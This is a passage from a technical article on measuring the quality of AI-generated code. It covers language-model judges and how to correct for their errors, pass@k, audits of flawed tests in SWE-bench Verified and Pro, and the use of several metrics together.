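    return 0
```

If `m` eventually stops when it runs on `w`, both functions return 0 for every `x`, so they are equivalent. If `m` runs forever, `first` never returns, so the functions are not equivalent. A perfect equivalence checker could therefore determine whether any program stops on any input. This is known as the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it.

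The proof rules out only a checker that is always right and always reaches an answer. A practical checker can prove many pairs equivalent, find inputs on which many other pairs differ, and leave the rest undecided. If the evaluator accepts only proven pairs, the checker never credits a program that behaves differently from the reference, but every undecided pair lowers c.

Strict equivalence can also be the wrong standard. Since version 3.12, Python's built-in `sum` has corrected for rounding errors when adding floating-point numbers, but a hand-written loop does not. For ten copies of 0.1, the developer's line returns 1.0 and the loop returns 0.9999999999999999. A perfect equivalence checker would reject the loop, although few people would consider it wrong. If the developer's code has a bug, the checker will accept only generated code with the same bug.

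### A judge for Java merge conflicts

A judge can allow for such differences, but we need to measure how often it is wrong. Shen measured this before using a judge to evaluate merge resolutions. A merge conflict arises when two developers change the same part of a file, and Shen's examples come from ConflictBench, a collection of 180 conflicts from open-source Java projects. It includes the developers' resolutions, the outputs of five traditional merge tools, and people's judgements of whether those outputs were desirable.

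The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was given the conflict, a proposed resolution and the developer's resolution, and decided whether the proposal was an acceptable match in meaning. Shen first gave it the tools' outputs. Five tools and 180 conflicts make 900 possible cases, but only 292 remained after removing the many that had no human label or that the tool had left unresolved, and a few that couldn't be compared.

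People had approved 181 of the 292 outputs, and the judge accepted 117 of those. It rejected all 111 that people had not approved. Its precision, the share of accepted outputs that people had approved, was therefore 100%. Its recall, the share of approved outputs that it accepted, was 64.6%. In the error model, c was 0.646 and f was 0.

Shen then tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model resolved 93 conflicts without seeing the developer's answer. A program checked each attempt for leftover conflict markers, syntax errors and duplicate declarations, and the model could retry up to four times. The developer's resolution could be located and compared in 67 cases. In 49 of these the two edits were genuinely incompatible, so resolving them required a decision. The results for those 49, with the tools scored by the same judge, were:

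| System | Accepted, of resolutions the judge scored | Accepted, of all 49 conflicts | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61.7% | 59.2% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.1% | 55.1% | 0 |
| AutoMerge | 47.4% | 36.7% | 10 |
| JDime | 54.8% | 34.7% | 16 |
| IntelliMerge | 48.1% | 26.5% | 22 |
| FSTMerge | 28.6% | 12.2% | 18 |
| KDiff3 | 50.0% | 4.1% | 45 |

Shen uses the lower of the two model results, about 55%, as the headline figure. The models lead the best tool by 18 to 22 points when an unresolved conflict counts as a failure. At least for JDime, the judge accepted the resolutions the tool did produce nearly as often as it accepted the models', so the models' advantage is mainly that they always produce one.

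Whether that makes them more useful depends on how much harm a wrong merge does. A tool that abstains leaves the conflict marked for a developer to resolve, while a bad resolution may go unnoticed. Counting both as failures is reasonable if a developer will review every proposal. In the all-conflicts column, some outputs that the judge never scored also count as failures, including ten from FSTMerge, so the tools' disadvantage isn't entirely due to abstention.

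Like the judge of log messages, this one can reject a valid alternative that differs in meaning from the developer's answer. In one case, the developer had kept only one side's edit. The judge failed both models' reasonable merges of the two sides but passed a baseline that always keeps the right-hand side.

Five of the 132 model resolutions that the judge scored still failed the structural check after all their retries. Three didn't parse and two had duplicate declarations. The judge accepted four of the five, partly because it saw only the conflict and the two resolutions. It therefore couldn't have noticed a declaration that duplicated one elsewhere in the file. But at least two of the four didn't parse. Shen concludes that a parser should check structure instead of a language model. The four acceptances also show that f was above zero for the models' outputs, even though it was zero for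 the tools'. Removing them lowers the two models' combined acceptance rate on genuine conflicts from 58.3% to 54% or 55%.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

An evaluator who has measured c and f can solve the error model, S = qc + (1 − q)f, for the share of valid outputs. Collecting the terms that contain q gives S = f + q(c − f), and therefore:

$$q = \frac{S - f}{c - f}$$

The formula comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language-model judges. The formula fails if c equals f, because the judge then accepts valid and invalid outputs equally often and its score contains no information about q.

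For GPT-5.4's merges, S is 0.551, c is 0.646 and f is 0, so q is 0.551/0.646, or about 0.85. On this estimate, people would approve about 85% of its resolutions, not 55%. The same calculation gives 96% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Dividing both scores by 0.646 widens the gap between the models from 6.6 points to about 10.

The 85% estimate is very uncertain. With only 49 conflicts and an estimated c, the interval that Lee and colleagues recommend runs from about 62% to 100%. More human labels would narrow the interval only partly, since much of the uncertainty comes from the small number of conflicts.

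Finding no false accepts in 111 cases also does not show that f is zero. If f were 2.7%, 111 correct rejections in a row would still happen 5% of the time. Setting f to 2.7% leaves GPT-5.4's estimate at about 0.85, because few of its resolutions would be invalid. The change would matter much more for a weak system, where a score of 5% corrects to 7.7% if f is zero but to only 3.7% if f is 2.7%.

### When the correction carries over

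Shen measured the judge's error rates on the tools' outputs, and the 85% figure is based on the assumption that they are the same on the models' outputs. According to Lee and colleagues, the judge has to accept the same share of valid outputs in the labelled and test sets, and the same share of invalid ones, but the sets may differ in how many valid outputs they contain. In their simulation, the correction remained unbiased when accuracy in the labelled set varied from 25% to 75% while accuracy in the test set stayed at 50%. So it doesn't matter in itself that people approved 62% of the tools' outputs and might approve more of the models'.

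There are good reasons to doubt that the condition holds here. Some of the labelled cases compared very different amounts of code, such as 24 lines from the tool with 2 from the developer. Shen notes that this can make the judge reject a good resolution. If the models' outputs had fewer such mismatches, c was higher for them than 0.646, and 85% is too high. The invalid code that the judge accepted suggests that f was higher too. Language models may also make more plausible mistakes than merge tools do. The estimate for GPT-5.4 changes as follows:

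| c for the model's outputs | f for the model's outputs | Estimated q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.646 | 0 | 85% |
| 0.646 | 0.10 | 83% |
| 0.80 | 0 | 69% |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 64% |

Comparisons between models are even more sensitive. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but with Mistral Large as the judge, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero.

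The judge was much worse at evaluating Gemma's answers than Qwen's, with a c − f of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. A correction that divides by such small numbers magnifies any mismatch. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model and reporting both c − f values with their uncertainty. This doesn't fully prevent errors. On mathematics questions, the measured difference in judge quality was small enough to be chance, but the shared correction still turned a true lead of 0.3 points into a deficit of 8.9.

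Labelling some of each model's own outputs avoids the problem, but then the evaluator may not need the judge. Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which a corrected judge gives a tighter estimate than having people label the same number of test outputs directly. For a judge with a c of 0.646 and an f of 0, the condition holds only if q is below about 45%, even when the judge can score unlimited outputs. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, met the condition. Shen could use ConflictBench's existing labels, but the two models produced only 132 resolutions that could be scored, fewer than half the number of labelled tool outputs, and people could have judged them all.

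### Scoring without a reference

A judge that doesn't see the developer's answer can't penalise an output for differing from it, but it also has less information to help it recognise mistakes. Shen tried such a judge on 20 conflicts where the two edits were compatible, so a correct merge could be worked out from the edits alone. It accepted 15 of the 16 good resolutions but also 2 of the 4 bad ones. Four cases are far too few to estimate f, but this pattern is the opposite of the one from the strict judge that saw the reference.

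*CRScore* (Naik, Alenius and colleagues, 2025) presents a reference-free score for code review comments. A small language model lists claims about a code change and its likely consequences, and code analysis tools add the problems they detect. An embedding model then matches the review's sentences to the items on this list. Conciseness is the share of sentences that match an item, comprehensiveness is the share of items that a sentence matches, and the overall score is their harmonic mean (F1). If two of a review's three sentences match, but they cover only one of four items, the score is 0.36.

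Two of the researchers rated reviews by nine systems. CRScore had a Spearman correlation of 0.54 with their relevance ratings, while BLEU's was almost zero. BLEU's correlation was 0.22 in the data from Jiang and colleagues, whose graders judged only whether a comment agreed with the developer's. The datasets differ, but this gap would be expected if BLEU partly measures agreement and hardly measures relevance to the code change.

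The best score in the comparison, 0.605, came from GPT-4o when it compared each review with the reference, which was the developer's comment. So even one imperfect reference can help a capable judge, although a formula that counts matching words gets almost nothing from it. On a scale of 1 to 5, the developers' comments averaged 2.13 for relevance, while GPT-3.5's averaged 2.90. The comparison may favor CRScore, because the raters worked from a corrected version of the same list of claims that it uses. Before the corrections, about 83% of the model's claims were accurate.

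Naik and colleagues found that CRScore tends to overrate reviews that quote code and underrate short ones such as "Why do we need these imports". It also replaces the developer's choice of topic with a model's list of topics, so a reviewer who finds a problem missing from the list gets no credit for it.

Palani and Setlur (2026), in *LEXARA-RF*, looked directly at what happens when scores with and without a reference disagree. Their subject was not code but systems that answer questions about data with a chart and a short explanation. Their 13 metrics check each answer against the question and the data, for example by recalculating the values in the chart. In 36 of 120 answers, the reference-free and reference-based scores differed by more than a set threshold. Two annotators classified the disagreements:

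- 44% were valid alternatives to the reference.
- 32% disclosed an assumption, such as a filter, in wording that made no difference to the meaning.
- 24% contained a real error.

The last two percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 36, so they must be approximate. They still suggest that about three quarters of the disagreements arose because the reference was too narrow. The classification covers only answers on which the two methods disagreed, so it leaves out errors that both missed. The metrics that recalculated something also agreed best with experts, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.74, compared with 0.42 to 0.52 for those that used a language model to judge qualities such as insight.

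### How often model judges misjudge code

Researchers can use test results to check judges that see neither the tests nor a reference. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, asked eight models whether functions written by models and humans met their descriptions, and compared the verdicts with test results. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, accepted 72% of the correct Java functions and 50% of the wrong ones. For Python, the figures were 46% and 35%. At those Python rates, the judge would accept 35% of the functions from a system that was always wrong and only 46% from one that was always right. Asking the judge to reason step by step made little difference.

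A newer model, GPT-4.1-mini, did considerably better. Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026), in *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge*, had it judge 5,641 Java functions written by small models. It accepted 84% of the correct functions and 23% of the wrong ones. About 30% of the functions passed their tests, but a judge with these error rates would accept 41%, so the uncorrected score is too high here.

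Training on labelled examples can change which mistakes a judge makes. Crupi and colleagues trained four small models on functions whose test results they knew. Before training, one of them, Llama 3.2, accepted 48% of wrong functions. Afterwards it accepted 8%, but it also rejected more correct ones. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with the tests and 1 is perfect agreement, the best trained judge scored 0.57, slightly above GPT-4.1-mini's 0.54.

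These judges are all well behind current models, so their error rates shouldn't be applied to newer ones, but the kind of mistake they made is more likely to persist. When Crupi and colleagues examined 223 wrong functions that their best judge had accepted, 60% contained an error in the algorithm, and another 11% lacked a check for missing values. Such code looks plausible, and the surest way to expose the error is to run the code on an input that triggers it.

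## Running the code, and tests written around one solution

A test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected value. If the function that sums the positive numbers in a list has the name `sum_positive`, one test for it is:

```python
assert sum_positive([3, -1, 4]) == 7
```

The loop and the renamed line pass, and the line with the reversed sign fails, so this test gets all three candidates right.

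Other tests for the same function do worse:

| Test | Renamed line (valid) | Loop (valid) | Reversed line (invalid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, −1, 4 gives 7 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| An empty list gives 0 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Ten copies of 0.1 give exactly 1.0 | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The second test accepts the reversed line because an empty list can't expose the wrong sign. Tests that cover too little, like this one, raise the false credit rate f. In recent versions of Python, the third test rejects the loop for a tiny rounding error. Checking more than the task requires in this way lowers the credit rate c.

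Benchmarks usually hide the tests from the model and count an output as correct only if it passes all of them. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* defends this standard because developers themselves rely on tests when deciding whether to accept new code.

### pass@k

A model may write different code each time it attempts a problem, so a single attempt is a noisy measure. The usual remedy is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes the tests, averaged over all problems. To estimate it, the evaluator generates n outputs for each problem, with n at least as large as k, and counts the number m that pass. The estimate for one problem is:

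$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of k outputs in which every output fails. Suppose 2 of 5 outputs pass. For k = 1, the estimate is 2/5. For k = 2, there are 10 possible pairs, 3 of which contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.

The shortcut of calculating 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 from the pass rate of 0.4 gives results that are too low on average. If a model solves a problem half the time, its true pass@2 is 0.75. Two outputs from this model will contain no successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time and two successes a quarter of the time. The shortcut gives 0, 0.75 and 1 respectively, which average 0.625. The formula above gives 0, 1 and 1, which average the correct 0.75.

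With a large k, the score measures whether a model can produce a correct program at all, but a programmer who has no tests wouldn't know which of the k programs to use. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. A version of Codex with further training produced at least one passing program among 100 for 77.5% of the problems, but choosing the program to which the model gave the highest average probability solved only 44.5%.

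### Outputs that tests can't grade

To run code from a real project, the evaluator needs the right versions of the language, the libraries and other software the code depends on. The evaluator also needs an isolated environment, because generated code can damage the machine it runs on. Mistakes in this setup can make good code fail. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task whose environment lacked a program that one test needed. The test was skipped, and the grader counted that as a failure. The software that reads test logs can also record the wrong outcome. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixes to this software changed the recorded outcomes of 79 patches (proposed code changes) on SWE-bench Verified.

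A review comment has no behaviour to test. A log statement runs, but the program usually works equally well with any message. A test could check the message's text, but unless the task had specified the wording, this would be exact match against the developer's answer. Tests for ordinary code sometimes contain the same kind of check.

### Tests that came with the developer's patch

SWE-bench, from which SWE-bench Verified was selected, takes its tasks from GitHub issues that developers have already resolved. The pull request that resolved the issue supplies both the reference patch and new tests. Some tests fail before the patch and pass after it, which shows that the patch fixed something. Others pass before and after, which shows that existing features still work. The model receives the issue and the old code, and its patch has to pass both groups of tests.

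The developer wrote the new tests to confirm one patch, not every patch that would resolve the issue. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reports that a function ignores its `copy` parameter. The test passes only if the code warns that the parameter is deprecated, in the exact words the developers settled on while discussing the pull request. A patch that makes the parameter work will fail, and so will one that gives the same warning in different words.

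OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three assigned to each task. They flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions. This figure errs on the side of caution, because a serious objection from any one reviewer was enough to flag a task. OpenAI drew the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified from those that passed this screening.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

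The screening missed many flaws. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks, or 27.6% of the benchmark, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of them. Tests for 35.5% of the 138 tasks enforced details of the developer's implementation, and tests for another 18.8% checked for functionality that the description did not mention. The remaining flawed tasks, 5.1%, had miscellaneous problems.

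The task pylint-4551 has the first kind of flaw. The issue asks that Python's type hints appear in the class diagrams a tool draws. The developer's patch happened to include a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it by name. If a model's patch has no function with that name, the import fails and the tests never run, however good the diagrams are.

In sympy-18199, the developer's pull request fixed three issues with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The tests check all three, but the task description covers only one, a missing root of zero. Models often fixed that issue and failed the tests for the other two.

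The 59.4% covers only the 138 tasks that OpenAI chose because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Unfair tests are one reason a model would keep failing, so the share of flawed tasks is probably higher in this group than in the whole benchmark. The figure corresponds to 82 tasks, so at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed.

A model can pass an unfair test if it remembers the developer's patch. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, django-14725, the tests require a new `edit_only` parameter that the issue does not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django, a web framework, might have added this parameter around version 4.1.

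OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in the benchmark, trying different prompts over 15 turns. For some tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description. Given only the identifier of one task, Gemini produced the new pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers where it belonged. These examples show that the models had seen some of the solutions in training, but they don't show how much this raised the models' scores.

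Narrow tests make this contamination more harmful. If a test is fair, remembering the patch helps a model only with problems it could not have solved otherwise. If the test requires an arbitrary name, a model that remembers the name passes while one that works out its own good solution fails, so their results differ for reasons unrelated to programming ability. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

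### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks, and its instructions add requirements and interface details to the original issue. Frontier models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew OpenAI's recommendation of the benchmark.

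An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents with access to the code investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 broken tasks (27.4%). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this review put the number at 249 (34.1%). Nobody reviewed the unflagged tasks as closely, so the estimate leaves out any faults that the filter missed. OpenAI describes four kinds of fault:

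- Overly strict tests enforce implementation details that the instructions don't specify.
- Underspecified instructions leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that a model could not reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests let incomplete solutions pass.
- Misleading instructions point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

Low-coverage tests raise f, and the other faults mostly lower c. A model can therefore still pass some broken tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of the benchmark must pass at least a third of the broken ones, whether through weak tests, lucky guesses or memorized solutions.

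Dan and colleagues later repaired or removed 480 of the same 731 tasks (66%). Nearly half of the 480 had changes only to the grading setup, such as running fewer unrelated tests, so 66% is not the share of tasks with wrong grades. In 141 tasks, the main problem was that the tests enforced a requirement the instructions never stated.

### Loosening the tests

The newest audit, *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026), checks only for overly strict tests. Two language models read each task's instructions and tests and assessed whether some reasonable, correct patch would fail. A task counted as too strict only if both models flagged it, which happened for 23% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-bench Pro.

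On tasks with known answers, the two models flagged 89% of those that earlier reviewers had found too strict and 4% of those considered fine. Correcting for these error rates with the formula for imperfect judges lowers the result for SWE-bench Verified only slightly, from 23.4% to 22.5%. But most of the tasks with known answers were clear cases, and the models may be less accurate on borderline ones.

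The 30 best public submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the others. The gap doesn't prove that the tests were unfair, since the flagged tasks could also be harder. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had a language model loosen the suspect requirements and reran 2,186 failed patches, 61% of which passed the looser tests.

Weakening any test lets more patches pass, so for comparison Aggarwal and Hu also forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. Of the patches that had failed the original tests, 29% passed the loosened ones, and most of these came from five tasks. Aggarwal and Hu inspected some of the patches from those tasks and found that, in four of the five, the patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test had rightly checked.

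Some of the 61% are probably wrong too. For example, one loosened test in the pylint project accepts any absolute path that contains the word "pylint", even one to the wrong folder. If all the newly passing patches were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks out of 500. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as upper limits.

### Tests that accept wrong patches

Many of the original tests were already too weak. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified in two stages. First, a language model wrote tests for code that the patch affected but the existing tests did not run. Next, it wrote plausible but incorrect patches and, for each one that still passed, added a test to reject it.

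The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones, about 20%. The leading system dropped from first place to fifth, with its score falling from 78.8% to 62.2%.

In django-10973, a patch has to send a database password to another program through an environment variable, whose value must be a string. The original test used only a string password, so 25 patches passed without converting other types. The stronger test also uses passwords that are not strings. The reference patch explicitly converts these to strings, but the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention non-string passwords. A reviewer could see the new test as a sensible check for a crash or as another unstated requirement taken from the reference.

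This is a general risk, because the language model was given the reference patch when it wrote the new tests. Yu and colleagues tried to automatically remove requirements specific to that patch, then inspected the results for all 500 tasks. In 53 tasks, the new tests were still tied to the reference, and the researchers revised those tests before the final count. These 53 tasks account for almost a quarter of the rejected patches. Without them, the total would fall from 2,184 to 1,683.

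They call 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but that figure is a share of tasks. As Wu and colleagues point out, it does not measure the share of valid patches that the tests would reject.

Comparing a patch's behaviour with the reference's does not establish whether the patch is correct either. Wu and colleagues discuss PatchDiff, a study that generated tests to find differences in behaviour and flagged 260 of 877 passing patches. People examined 77 of the flagged patches and judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. So many were uncertain because issues often do not cover the inputs on which the patch and the reference differ.

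The two errors partly cancel out in a benchmark's average, so the average could be right even if the wrong patches get credit. Stronger tests lowered the scores of the 30 leading submissions by 14.6 points on average, while looser tests could raise them by up to 12. But adding these figures wouldn't give a corrected score, since both depend on a language model's interpretation of the task.

### Checking tests against several patches

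A test suite written for one solution can be tried on others before anyone uses it for grading. In *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), coding agents wrote tests for 619 tasks. The researchers ran each suite on the original code, the reference patch and a pool of other patches, with an average of 45 correct and 89 incorrect per task. To succeed fully, a suite had to fail on the original code, pass on the reference, accept every correct patch and reject every incorrect one.

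| Model that wrote the tests | Fails on the original code and passes on the reference | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Fully successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

Well over half of GPT-5.6 Sol's tests would look fine if an evaluator checked them only against the reference patch. Yet on average they accept only about half of the correct patches (c ≈ 0.5). The 9.2% is partly due to the strict definition, under which a suite is unsuccessful if it misjudges even one of more than a hundred patches.

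A patch is labeled correct if it passes the benchmark's official tests, so flaws in those tests can make the labels wrong. Lu and colleagues first removed tasks with weak or overly specific tests, but any that remain could put a valid alternative in the incorrect pool. In one example, the official tests check the order of a list of network addresses, though the issue does not specify an order. An agent's test that ignores the order scores lower because it accepts a patch that the official tests reject.

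Other projects create the additional solutions deliberately. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), engineers wrote 100 new tasks, nearly half of which come with alternative, lazy and adversarial patches that the grader has to classify correctly. This checks whether the grader rejects valid solutions or accepts invalid ones, before a model attempts the task.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents? (2026)* applies the idea to SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks. When a language model flags a test as possibly too strict, an agent has to write a patch that follows the instructions but differs from the reference in the disputed detail. The flag counts only if the test rejects that patch. Running the test replaces part of the model's judgment, but a model still has to decide whether the alternative is reasonable.

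Most repairs in that audit, and many by Dan and colleagues, keep the tests unchanged and add the missing requirement to the instructions. In one SWE-bench Pro task, agents reported the name of a Mac application as `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`. Once the instructions said to remove the extension, all five systems that Dan and colleagues tried solved the task, which none of their earlier setups had solved.

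The repair raises c by making the other answer invalid. It also narrows what the score measures, from solving a loosely described problem to following more detailed instructions. Dan and colleagues checked each revised set of instructions by having an engineer who had not seen the original task or the reference patch write a solution. A passing solution showed that the instructions were sufficient for at least one person, but other valid solutions could still fail.

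Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* keeps the instructions loose and adapts the tests to each solution. An agent follows an expert-designed procedure to write behavioural tests for each submission, so the tests can call a function by whatever name the model chose. However, two submissions may get different tests, so a difference in their scores could come from the agent that wrote the tests.

### Rubrics based on the repository

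Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, use no tests. An agent explores the project as it was before the developer's change and writes a rubric, typically with about ten yes-or-no criteria that any correct patch should meet. The agent sees the length of the reference patch but not its content. Each criterion has a weight of 1, 2 or 3. A second language model reads a patch and marks whether it meets each criterion. The score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria. With weights of 3, 3, 2 and 1, a patch that misses only the criterion with weight 2 scores 7/9, or 0.78.

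To check whether the rubric scores are meaningful, Gerek and colleagues applied them to 7,291 patches for SWE-bench Verified. In a random pair of one passing and one failing patch for the same task, the passing patch gets the higher score about 83% of the time, counting ties as half. The tests have faults, so perfect agreement with them would not be ideal.

In the task django-16667, for example, a date field crashes when someone submits a very large year. Most of the submitted patches reuse the field's existing response to invalid dates, but the test requires the string `0-0-0`, which does not appear in the issue. None of the 15 patches passes, though the rubric gives nine of them full marks. Aggarwal and Hu use the same task as an example of an overly strict test.

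The rubric also caught a mistake that the tests missed. In django-14122, a patch stops unwanted fields from affecting how a database query groups its results, but also removes some wanted ones. It passes the tests but scores only 0.083 on the rubric. The low score is partly undeserved, because some of the criteria it fails describe how the reference patch works.

Hiding the reference from the agent that writes the rubric does not completely remove the reference's influence. The rubric ranks passing patches above failing ones 87% of the time when the passing patches resemble the reference, but only 76% when they are written differently. This could be because the agent remembers the original fix from training, or because it tends to take the same conventional approach as the developer.

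The model that marks the criteria is not always consistent. Four patches made the same change to a default setting in Django and nothing else, yet three scored 0.76 and one scored 0.24. The model can also give a high score to code that won't run. One patch to Astropy, an astronomy library, contained a badly indented line that made the import fail, but scored 0.943. A syntax check would have caught the error without building the project or running any tests.

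## Using several metrics together

An evaluator who had run a syntax check alongside the rubric would have known to look at the badly indented Astropy patch again. This is the reason for reporting a metric suite, which is several metrics used together because each looks at a different aspect of the output. Exact match penalises every difference from the reference. Data-flow matching, one of the four parts of CodeBLEU, ignores variable names, and tests ignore everything except the behaviour they check. When two metrics disagree about an output, the disagreement is a clue to what kind of difference it contains:

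| Pattern | Likely reading | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Low overlap with the reference, tests pass | A valid alternative, such as the loop | The tests cover too little |
| High overlap, tests fail | A near-copy with a fatal change, such as the reversed line | A fault in the tests or their environment |
| High overlap, tests pass | A correct answer close to the developer's | A memorised answer, or a near-copy whose error the tests miss |
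| Low overlap, tests fail | A wrong answer | A valid answer without a name or message that the tests demand |
| Low BLEU, full marks for syntax and data flow | Renamed variables | Renamed variables plus a wrong comparison sign |
| No exact match, but a judge finds the same meaning | The same content in other words | The judge overlooked a wrong detail |
| A judge accepts the output without the reference and rejects it with the reference | A valid answer with different content | An error that only the reference reveals |

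How far to trust a combination of scores depends on how often the model's outputs are valid. Suppose the tests accept 95% of valid outputs and 10% of invalid ones. If 60 of a model's 100 outputs are valid, about 57 valid and 4 invalid ones pass, so a passing output is valid 93% of the time. If only 5 are valid, about 5 valid and 9 or 10 invalid ones pass, so a passing output is valid only a third of the time. In that case, an output that passes the tests but has low overlap with the reference is more likely to be an invalid output the tests missed than a valid alternative.

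### Errors from a shared reference

Using several metrics together adds much less information when they share a source of error. Exact match, BLEU, CodeBLEU and embedding scores such as CodeBERTScore all compare the output with the same reference answer. If the developer who wrote that answer did something unusual, a conventional solution will score low on all of them.

The effect on an average is easy to calculate. Suppose each of k metrics has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two metrics have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is kσ², plus ρσ² for each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the mean:

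$$\text{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{\sigma^2\,(1 + (k-1)\rho)}{k}$$

With four metrics and ρ = 0.9, this is 0.925σ², so averaging removes less than a tenth of the variance. With ρ = 0.2, it is 0.4σ². Adding more metrics of the same kind hardly helps, because the variance can't fall below ρσ². Twenty metrics at ρ = 0.9 still leave 0.905σ², more than twice the variance of four metrics at ρ = 0.2.

The formula covers only the part of the error that varies around its average. If all four metrics score valid alternatives 0.3 too low on average, their mean is also 0.3 too low, whatever ρ is.

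The candidates for summing the positive numbers in a list show this bias. Edit similarity, BLEU, ROUGE-L and chrF average 0.41 for the loop and 0.88 for the line with the reversed sign, so the average ranks the wrong program first, as each metric does alone. Suppose an evaluator adds a test result, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and averages all five numbers. The loop rises to 0.53 and the reversed line falls to 0.70, so the wrong program still ranks first. The test would need about a third of the total weight to reverse the order, but it has only a fifth because the average in effect counts similarity to the reference four times.

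### The matrix of traits and methods

Campbell and Fiske designed a table that exposes this problem. It shows the correlation between every pair of measures when at least two traits are each measured by at least two methods. The matrix below uses invented numbers for two properties of generated functions, correctness and readability. One method compares parts of the code with the reference, using data flow for correctness and names and comments for readability. In the other, reviewers rate each property without seeing the reference.

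| Invented example | Correctness, by similarity | Readability, by similarity | Correctness, by reviewers | Readability, by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, by similarity | (1.00) | | | |
| Readability, by similarity | 0.85 | (1.00) | | |
| Correctness, by reviewers | **0.30** | 0.25 | (0.80) | |
| Readability, by reviewers | 0.28 | **0.35** | 0.40 | (0.75) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which are perfect for a formula but not for reviewers. The bold numbers are correlations between different methods of measuring the same trait. Campbell and Fiske call these the validity diagonal and require them to be clearly above zero and large enough to encourage further study. Each should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by different methods. Those are 0.25 and 0.28 here, and the bold values are only slightly higher.

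The similarity scores fail the next test, which is that two measures of the same trait should correlate more strongly than measures of two traits that share a method. The two similarity scores correlate at 0.85, far above the same-trait correlations of 0.30 and 0.35. Most of what they share comes from the reference, so an evaluator would be mistaken to report them as separate evidence about correctness and readability. The reviewers' ratings have a milder version of the same problem, at 0.40, since a reviewer who likes the look of a function may also assume that it works.

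A suite of only overlap metrics can't be tested this way, because it has one method and no validity diagonal. It can also be hard to decide what counts as a separate method. For example, a language model that grades an output against the reference is a different instrument from BLEU but uses the same reference. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a recent proposal to extend the framework, gives ambiguous distinctions between traits and methods as one reason that statistical versions of the framework are not more widely used.

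*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns the matrix's logic into two simpler tests that need no second method. Both compare scores before and after outputs are altered. Sensitivity is the share of deliberately damaged outputs that score lower than the originals. Stability is 1 minus the average change in score after an edit that should preserve quality, such as rephrasing.

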